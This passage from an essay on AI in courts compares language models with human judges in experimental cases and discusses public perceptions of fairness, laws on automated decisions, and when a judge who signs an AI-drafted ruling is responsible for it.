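GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most about the sympathetic defendant whose conviction the precedent supported. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time, although on the same law they all upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. The judges were also twice as likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction when the precedent was on his side. This is harder to explain, but it may be chance, since there were only about eight judges for each version.

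GPT-4o was also less faithful to precedent than it first appears. The precedent clearly had an effect, since GPT-4o upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 per cent when it favoured the defendant. But upholding a conviction in the second group meant going against the precedent, and GPT-4o did this more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model had learned from legal texts that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. The precedent was persuasive and not binding, so rejecting it was lawful.

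None of the judges, the students or GPT-4o mentioned sympathy as a ground for the decision. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and the judges in 61 per cent of theirs. Three judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it, a mistake GPT-4o never made. They may have done so because they had only an hour.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it acknowledged the Croat's work for reconciliation but said this did not reduce his guilt. They also told it to decide as a legal realist. Realists hold that policy and moral views, as well as legal rules, shape judges' decisions, and many think this is often good. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction and offered policy arguments for the existing law. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted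 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Sympathy affected some of them, but at one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the test, was unaffected by sympathy and differed from the judges by 58 to 60 percentage points on average. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably came close to doing that.

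### A car accident and a damages cap

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal, which few American judges ever hear. Spamann and Daniel Klerman had already given the case to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge has to choose between Kansas law, which at the time capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap.

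In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, where a clear rule required applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

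GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs. The judges reached it 52 per cent of the time, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Court and place of accident | Expected result | Judges who reached it, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges who reached it, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming court, Kansas accident | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming court, Nebraska accident | No cap | 100% | 75% |
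| South Dakota court, Kansas accident | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota court, Nebraska accident | Cap | 18% | 33% |

Only a few judges saw each version, and sympathy made no statistically significant difference overall. The cap seems to have mattered more, since only 31 per cent of the judges applied it, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had read a gruesome account of the woman's injuries thought it unjust to deny her most of the money. In real cases, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps, including Kansas's, which held in 2019 that the state's cap violated the right to a jury trial.

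The figure of 52 per cent probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends had rented the car there, the accident happened there and the woman was treated there, which is a respectable argument. In the four Wyoming versions, where the rule left no room for such an argument, the judges followed it 77 per cent of the time on a simple average, still well below GPT-5's rate.

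Gemini 3 Pro also reached the expected result every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of which state's court was hearing the case, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026.

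### Law or justice, but not both

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, when a legal rule conflicts with justice. Across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, the people weighed law and justice against each other, whereas models told to follow the law largely ignored justice and models told to do justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when the instructions mentioned sympathy or asked them to predict what judges would do.

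A program that behaved like these three models might evict the tenant in the earlier example, whose payment failed at the bank, if told to apply the statute. If told to do justice, it might excuse her, but it might also excuse a tenant who had never tried to pay. Aristotle's judge would take the statute seriously and still ask whether her case called for an exception. The models seemed to need someone to tell them in advance whether to put law or justice first, although newer ones may be better at this.

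Some legal standards require judgment even when nobody wants an exception. The tenant's landlord, for example, had to repair the boiler within a reasonable time. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities of this kind, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and companies. Patel and colleagues told the models to give only a number, without reasoning, so a model that first writes out an argument might answer differently.

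Other research also finds less noise in models' decisions than in people's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave more uniform sentences than 123 retired judges did in two fictional cases of rape and violence. But consistent models can differ sharply from one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract. All of them correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable, yet GPT-5 recommended a breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9 per cent of cases. Giving advice is different from judging, but a ministry choosing between suppliers might also be unknowingly choosing a view of when contracts should be kept.

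### Error or equity

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in using the word "errors" for the judges' departures from the expected result, but they doubt that the word always fits. If judges sometimes bend the law to avoid results that people would find outrageous, they may help keep the law acceptable. Posner, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, also points out that GPT-4o decided cases like a law student. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

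The argument from the model's resemblance to students is weak. Students lack a judge's experience of witnesses and lawyers, but they may still be better at applying a precedent carefully in an hour. A model that resembles them in that one task could be better or worse than a judge at others. The judges' results also show little sign of wisdom gained from experience, since the judges were tougher on the sympathetic defendant when the law favoured him.

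Aristotle's idea of equity is a better way to tell a justified departure from a mistake. He writes that the law "takes the usual case" (quoted in Scharffs, 2001, *Adjudication and the problems of incommensurability*), so a departure is justified if the lawmaker would have wanted an exception. Leniency towards the Croat defendant does not meet this test. His later work for reconciliation might justify a shorter sentence, but it does not show that the rule on aiding and abetting works badly in his case.

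Avoiding the damages cap also fails the test, though it is more tempting. A cap affects only people whose damages exceed the limit, so legislators who pass one must expect some badly injured people to lose money. A judge who avoids it out of concern for the victim is disagreeing with the legislature rather than correcting an oversight. South Dakota's standard may leave the judge free to do this, but Wyoming's rule does not. The tenant whose payment the bank lost has a much better claim to equity, because it is hard to believe that anyone wanted the statute to evict her. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments includes a case like hers, so they do not show whether GPT-5 would recognise one.

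Judges who depart from the law can also make it harsher. Posner and Saran recount a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues found that a statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did. Using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without any increase in crime. Many judges had apparently considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the law excluded. A realist might defend them for adapting the statute to public concerns, but defendants were jailed as a result.

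Scoring a model against an agreed answer therefore works poorly where people disagree about whether the law should give way. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes assessing such systems for accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. GPT-4.1, for example, was consistent but insensitive to which court's rule applied. These measures could identify such a model, but they would not determine how much sensitivity to a litigant's hardship is too much.

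### Cases that the law has not settled

Sometimes there is no settled law to depart from. Alston and Lehr (2026), in *On (Human) Adjudication*, identify three kinds of hard case in which they think the decisive judgment must remain human. In novel cases, social or technological change has produced facts that the law was not designed for. If an energy company had switched off the tenant's boiler remotely by mistake, the drafters of the housing statute might never have considered whether this counted as the landlord's default. In imprecise cases, everyone knows the facts, but the legal standard does not show whether they meet it, as with the word "caused". In the third kind, the competing interests have no common measure, such as one family's need for a home and another's need for the rental income.

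Alston and Lehr argue that a program can weigh evidence only against values someone has already fixed, but in a hard case the court is supposed to work out what those values should be. They do not expect better technology to change this. They would let AI assist with routine matters and help limit bias and noise.

Katz and Zamir's results fit this argument, since their models depended on the instructions to settle whether law or justice should prevail. But three older models are weak evidence for a permanent limit. A language model may change its answer after reading a good argument from the tenant's lawyer, even though nobody has given it a list of values and their weights. Judges also come to a case with values shaped by their upbringing and training. Alston and Lehr would have to show that judges can revise their values during a case in a way that no program could, and these experiments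 do not test that.

Their political point is more convincing. They say that AI moves the political choice in hard cases to whoever designs and governs the system, rather than removing it. The contract experiment gives some idea of how this could happen. The models' arithmetic matched, so their opposite advice probably reflected values acquired in training. If such a model decided a real dispute, the losing party could challenge its reading of the contract but could not question the people who had shaped its values, because they would not be in court.

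### Permission to depart from a rule

A judge who evicts the tenant can cite the statute if anyone objects, but one who lets her stay because of the bank's failure has to give the landlord another reason to wait for his money. The landlord can then reply that the tenant should have paid a day earlier, or that his own mortgage payment is due. An appeal court can decide whether the exception was justified, and Parliament can write it into the statute or forbid it. Without the judge's explanation, nobody could easily tell equity from favouritism. So it is more important that someone answers for a decision when judges may depart from the rules than when they must apply them.

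The judges in the experiments did not give this kind of explanation. Those who may have gone easy on the Croat did not mention sympathy, and most opinions in the accident case did not mention how much money the cap would cost the victim. If these judges were trying to do justice, they left out the reason other people would most have wanted to examine. Posner and Saran argue that a machine that perfectly imitated judges would decide on one ground and write an opinion on another. They doubt that any democracy would accept such a machine, though democracies have long put up with judges who do the same.

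Some deciders can show mercy without having to explain it. A jury, for example, can acquit someone who is plainly guilty under a law it considers unjust. But this power works only in the defendant's favour. In a dispute between landlord and tenant, mercy to one is usually a loss to the other, and the loser has good reason to ask for an explanation.

Parliament could tell the program to spare any tenant whose payment failed because of a bank error, and the program would still only be applying the law. If Parliament instead gave it a general power to depart from the statute whenever the statute causes injustice, the program would make choices that no legislator had considered. Posner said in his lecture that when a case is very close, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can argue about a machine's coin toss too, but he and Saran think that voters would not accept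 a judge they cannot influence through appointments and other means. This suggests that Posner also wants someone the public can criticise and replace. That is a good reason to have a person decide on exceptions, but it applies less to the original case, where the tenant asks for no exception and the statute plainly requires eviction.

### How fair the public finds machine judges

What people think of machine judges matters even to someone who cares only about results. The American psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied how authorities reach decisions as well as who wins, found that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites his research as evidence that perceived procedural fairness affects both compliance with the law and whether people see government action as legitimate. If tenants thought the program unfair, they might ignore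 its orders, and landlords might stop making repairs.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentencing. The descriptions varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap.

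A hearing improved the ratings of both human and algorithmic judges. Fuller thought that adjudication depends on letting the parties present evidence and arguments, and participants evidently saw a point in this even before a machine. They rated an algorithm that offered a hearing about as fair as a human who did not, and understandable decisions narrowed the gap between human and machine in a similar way. These comparisons favour the machine, however, because they pair an algorithm using a better procedure with a person using a poorer one.

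Chen and colleagues also found that participants' views about how accurate and thorough the decision was explained more of the gap than their views about whether the judge understood the litigant or gave her a voice. The researchers conclude that the gap might shrink or disappear if people had figures showing that algorithms were more accurate.

More recent experiments also test a third arrangement, in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this with 7,651 participants. The arrangement closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the person barely examined the recommendation. It closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026),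 an experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated decisions by an AI judge as less fair, but rated joint human–AI decisions about as fair as human ones.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges, but more approval of them among racial and ethnic minorities than in the majority population. Distrust of existing courts could explain this difference. The higher approval is in some tension with the later result for Black liberals, who still saw some unfairness when a person had the final say over an algorithm. Minority participants may have separate concerns about judges and about machines, which a single fairness rating cannot distinguish.

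### A value or a habit

If people prefer human judges mainly because they think machines are careless, the preference should fade as the machines' record improves. The analysis of participants' beliefs supports this prediction only weakly, because it was exploratory and because someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge for other reasons may also rate its accuracy lower. The offenders Mandeep Dhami describes preferred a human even when they knew the human might make more mistakes. The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and people facing eviction might care more about who decides, or might care only about winning.

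The finding about minimal review has two possible interpretations. People may not care much whether a human exercises judgment, and a human's presence may be enough to reassure them. Or they may want someone to be responsible and assume that anyone with the final say must be, in which case they value answerability but are poor at noticing when it is missing. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court that cared only about its fairness ratings would have little reason to pay for a careful reviewer.

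Public values may also change once machines are in use. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI courts would both encourage and benefit from a move away from "equitable justice", which relies on moral discretion, towards a more codified kind. People who had never had a human judge might not miss one, but that would not prove earlier generations wrong to want one, because people often stop asking for things they don't expect to get. Still, some preferences deserve to fade. A century ago, many litigants would probably have rated a woman judge as less fair than a man, and it was right to appoint women anyway.

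Better experiments could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could tell participants that the judge and the program have equally good records, describe the same hearing before each, and show them the same four pages. They could then ask how many extra wrongful evictions people would accept in order to have a judge, and ask tenants the same question after several years of rulings by the program. If the preference disappeared once people learned about the records, that would suggest it rested on a belief about accuracy. If it persisted, Kaplow and Shavell could still call it a taste, so anyone who thinks the court owes the tenant a human judge would need a moral argument as well as the survey results.

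## Is a human who approves a machine's draft responsible for it?

In a third way of producing the tenant's four-page ruling, the program drafts it, and a judge reads the draft, changes it if he disagrees, and signs. Most official policy on AI in courts adopts this arrangement because it is meant to combine the program's speed with a person who answers for the result. Many participants in the fairness experiments were content with such an arrangement even when the person barely looked at the recommendation. But if the judge only adds his name, the tenant is in much the same position as when nobody read the ruling.

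### Two systems already in use

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, opened an "AI Arbitrator" to construction cases in November 2025. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its past awards and on expert-labelled examples. The system now handles commercial cases too, but only those with two parties and no oral evidence, and both sides must opt in.

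Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and files evidence and arguments, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The system summarises each side's case, and the parties can correct the summaries. It also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. According to the association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the system then lists the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses them, takes his comments and drafts an award. He may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

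The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so the losing firm cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote half the award or signed it unchanged. The firm may ask him to correct a clerical or arithmetical error, but he cannot reconsider the decision. It also agrees in advance not to sue him or call him as a witness. Judges have similar protection, but the loser in court can usually appeal.

The American Arbitration Association gives two accounts of who decides. It says on its web page that only the human does, but under its rules both parties consent to the system making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises "as needed" and finalises. An earlier version of that clause did not mention revising.

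Experience with the system is limited. It had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and attributes its figures to early results, but the firm's article quotes the same range and was written before any award had been issued, so the range probably began as an estimate.

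In England's Online Civil Money Claims service, a judge reviews a program's calculation only if the debtor or creditor asks. Someone who admits a debt can propose a repayment plan, which the Ministry of Justice defines as payment by a later date or in instalments. If the creditor rejects the plan, a program calculates the instalments from the debtor's finances. Lord Justice Birss, then deputy head of civil justice, used this example in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Deputy Head of Civil Justice* to show that English justice already relies partly on algorithms. The Law Gazette reported him saying that the old paper formula was "not really secret but nor was it published in any clear way", and that two versions were in use. Court staff, rather than judges, applied that formula before the program took over the calculation.

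The service still worked this way in mid-2026, as Meliniotis describes it, though the government has written that it expects more automation. Doughty Street Chambers' *Lord Justice Birss considers AI in civil justice* reports that England's committee for online court rules now has a remit over property and possession claims, and that work has begun on a new digital system. This gives the tenant some reason to follow what happens next, though nothing in the announcement suggests that a program will decide evictions.

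An arbitrator has to sign every award, even if he gave it little attention. The English judge sees only the cases in which somebody objected, and nobody claims that she decided the rest. She is therefore more likely to give real attention to the cases she sees, but debtors who do not know that they can ask for a judge's attention do not get it.

### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. This right would be easy to evade if any human signature were enough to take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, in a case where a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court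 held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a program's draft might count as the decision if judges hardly ever changed one. Article 22 would still allow a national law to authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version of the rule, which now depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

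Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own. The Act's binding articles classify AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk. They require that the people overseeing it be able to override it and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date for such systems to December 2027.

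India's draft regulations divide the work by task and leave AI clerical jobs such as transcription. In Moscow in June 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that AI could not "evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion", and The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026) reports that he said the draft regulations reflect this limit. Such a rule would forbid the program's four pages even if a judge signed them, because they evaluate the evidence about the letter and the heaters.

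Some lawyers think that human rights treaties already require a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal but does not say that it must be human, which nobody drafting it in 1950 would have thought necessary. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (Polish for "the right to be judged by a human"), argues that the requirement is implicit and that states should make it explicit. Farooqui also reports that Europe's bar associations want the same guarantee and that Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, has said that the right to a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". European courts have not yet considered the question.

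Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, finds the requirement in the case law on fairness. The European Court of Human Rights holds that a trial is fair only if the court has "truly heard" the parties, meaning that it has properly examined their submissions. He doubts that AI can do this except in simple matters such as undisputed invoices, but programs have become much better at examining evidence since he wrote. His argument also counts against a human judge who signs a draft without looking at the file, because that judge has not examined the tenant's submissions either.

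The United States Supreme Court had said something similar in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He meant that subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise it himself.

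When the case went back, the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get the gist and had taken home the firms' briefs and a transcript of the argument to read. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down his order for a different reason, but declined to examine how closely he had studied the evidence, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes. American law therefore requires the person who decides a case to think about it, but usually doesn't allow anyone to ask whether he did.

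### Detecting a ruling that nobody made

Courts can sometimes infer from a ruling's mistakes that nobody thought about it. In April 2026 the Québec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. The arbitrator had dismissed a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments because it missed a 90-day deadline. An AI tool had invented every legal source he cited. The court found that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) summarizes the rule as saying that AI may assist the decision but not drive it.

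According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, AI drafting alone would not have invalidated the award if the arbitrator had checked his sources. But if the tool had cited real cases and he had signed without reading them, he would have delegated just as much, and the award would probably have stood. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect such reliance when an award contains no glaring errors. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, an earlier American case that raised the issue, the losing consumer's lawyers had so little evidence that they showed ChatGPT a paragraph of the award and asked whether AI had written it.

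In July 2025, Julien Neals, an American federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case, and Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. Lawyers had noticed false quotations in both, and Wingate's order also named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a clerk had used a similar tool, Perplexity. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and described new checks.

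The two judges answered for what had happened, in public and under their own names, which no program could have done. But they answered for releasing a draft too early, and only because it contained mistakes that outsiders could see. Better tools will make fewer such mistakes, so there will be less evidence when a judge has not done his part, and there would be none in the tenant's case, where the draft is right.

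### From author to publisher

Meliniotis thinks that AI assistance threatens human judging more than full automation does. He imagines an adjudicator with hundreds of pages to read and little time, who lets an AI system summarise them, list the issues and suggest a decision. The summary gives the adjudicator a first impression of which delays and notices are important, and people find it hard to escape a first impression. After many drafts that look sound, he has less reason to work through the papers himself and less practice in doing so. He turns from an author into an editor and finally into a "mere publisher". By then, Meliniotis adds, the adjudicator can hardly explain why he should still be part of the process.

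Experiments support part of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot to consult, which was secretly set to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

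Judges do not always defer, however. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing a judge a defendant's risk scores had little overall effect on bail decisions. But a judge can ignore a score without extra work, whereas one who rejects a four-page draft has to write another four pages, which gives him a reason to approve it besides any trust he has in the program.

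A person who approves a machine's draft can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, writing in 2019, called a "moral crumple zone". She meant a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although he had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

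A judge who has to approve forty machine drafts in a morning might approve one that unlawfully evicts a family. Newspapers would print his name, and the ministry could say that a judge had made the final decision. The public would have someone to blame, but no judge would have considered the family's case. The officials who set the pace of his work would deserve much of the blame. He would deserve some too, because he signed a statement that he had decided the case when he had not.

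### Drafts by law clerks

American judges have signed their clerks' drafts for generations, and few people think this makes the clerk the judge. If this practice is acceptable, objecting to a program's draft might seem arbitrary.

It is easier to accept a judge signing an opinion her clerk drafted because she has read the briefs, has often heard the argument, and usually tells the clerk which side should win before the clerk starts writing. She can also ask the clerk why a paragraph is there, and the clerk can warn her that the opinion will not work. These features involve the judge as much as the clerk, and a judge who used a program could keep most of them.

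Not everyone accepts even this much help. UK Supreme Court judges typically write their own judgments, according to Smith's *No judicial drones*, an article about a 2025 study in which twelve British judges discussed AI. One of them lets an assistant analyse the cases or draw up a chronology, but then goes to the cases and documents personally. Meliniotis would not let AI do even that preparatory work. He would confine it to clerical tasks and, at most, helping to express conclusions the adjudicator has already reached. That seems too strict, since a judge who goes back to the documents can notice what a summary left out. Some of the twelve judges thought AI might prepare first drafts in high-volume courts.

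Delegation to people can also go badly wrong. From 1994 to 2007, an appeal court in Louisiana left petitions from prisoners without lawyers to its staff director, Jerrold Peterson, who prepared the refusals without any judge reading the petitions. Peterson revealed the arrangement in a note he left when he killed himself, and Louisiana's supreme court then sent the petitions back for judges to consider. Each refusal had carried a judge's authority, but the prisoners had not received what the law promised them.

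Although Peterson, the clerk, had no authority to decide the petitions, he had weighed the prisoners' reasons. When a judge signs a program's draft unread, no one has weighed the reasons in the case. A judge therefore has to do more with a program's draft than with a good clerk's if anyone is to hold the reasons it gives.

### Conditions for owning a draft

It seems reasonable to say that a judge who signs a machine's draft is responsible for the ruling, as well as for signing it, if four things are true. He knew the record well enough to notice what the draft omitted. He could have reached another result, in practice as well as in law. He could defend the reasons without help from the draft or the program. And he had time to do all this.

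| Who signed | Knew the record? | Could reach another result? | Could defend the reasons unaided? | Had time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary Wallace | Partly, mostly from the briefs | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Louisiana judges | No | In law, but they never considered it | No | They took none |
| Arbitrator with an AI draft | He can, since everything is on paper | Yes, but a rewrite is extra work | Perhaps, but the parties cannot call him to testify | At most five business days |
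| English judge reconsidering instalments | Yes, if she reads a short file | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Unlike the other conditions, time has no value of its own. A judge who understood the case in two minutes would be as responsible for the ruling as one who took an hour. But a rule about caseloads is easier to enforce than one about understanding, because anyone can count a judge's cases, while nobody can directly observe what he understood and courts are reluctant to ask.

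The four conditions are still not quite enough. Imagine a judge who reads the whole file and is such a good lawyer that he can defend almost anything. In the program's draft, "caused" means "made the difference". He finds this convincing and signs. If the draft had used "contributed to" instead, he would have found that convincing too, and the tenant would have kept her home. He knows the record, has the power to disagree and can defend the reasons, but the program chose between the two meanings.

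To make the choice his own, he has to compare the two readings and prefer one. He could write down a provisional view before opening the draft. Or the program could, like Volokh's imaginary machine, write the best opinion for each side without recommending either. He would then have to choose between them, and neither choice would take more work than the other.

A court could also test its judges by occasionally giving them a flawed draft and stopping it before it took effect. If a judge approves 500 drafts in a row, they may all have been good or he may have stopped reading, and his response to the flawed ones would show which. Some judges would find this insulting, but airports test the staff who watch their X-ray screens in the same way.

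A judge who writes his own rulings in a crowded possession court might fail some of these conditions. He may have skimmed the file and be unable to defend his reading of the statute an hour later, though he at least chose the result himself. Such failures would show that the existing court gives tenants less than it should, not that the conditions are too strict.

### The tenant's judge as reviewer

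Suppose the judge has three hours for forty possession claims, each with a draft from the program. That gives him four and a half minutes per case. The four-page draft in the tenant's case contains perhaps 1,600 words, which take over six minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so he cannot finish it, let alone look at her letter or the rent account. He can still be asked to answer for the eviction, but he would have to learn the reasons first, much as the minister would.

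With ten cases instead of forty, the judge has eighteen minutes for each. He can check that 2,300 is more than two months' rent and look for what the draft leaves out. Suppose the tenant's papers included a receipt for 600 that she had paid a plumber to try to repair the boiler, and the program had missed it. Without the landlord's default she would have owed 1,700, which is less than two months' rent, so she could stay. Someone who read only the draft would find no error in its arithmetic. In the original case there is no such receipt, but the judge has to look at her papers to know that.

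The judge should also tell the tenant the result in his own words. English judges often give short rulings aloud in such cases, and one who has to explain to the tenant why the heaters do not prevent her eviction will soon find out whether he understands the draft. She can then question the person who decided, and he can change his mind before he makes the order. If he can explain the result this way and has considered the other reading of "caused", he is as responsible for the eviction as the judge who wrote all four pages himself.

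This kind of review takes time, which reduces the benefit of the program. In the deposit example, the judges had time to decide 6,000 of the 10,000 claims. They could review drafts in all 10,000 only if a proper review took at most 60 per cent as long as deciding a case from scratch. If it took longer, some tenants would go back to waiting, or the judges would start to skim.

The court could instead copy the instalment system, letting the program issue the eviction order and having a judge hear the case afresh if the tenant objects. Judges would have more time for people who want a judge to hear their case. But the order could not be enforced until the judge had ruled, because a hearing is of little use to someone who has already lost her home. The court would also have to make objecting very easy, because a tenant who is behind with the rent, has no lawyer and has just received four pages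 of sound legal argument may well assume there is nothing left to say.
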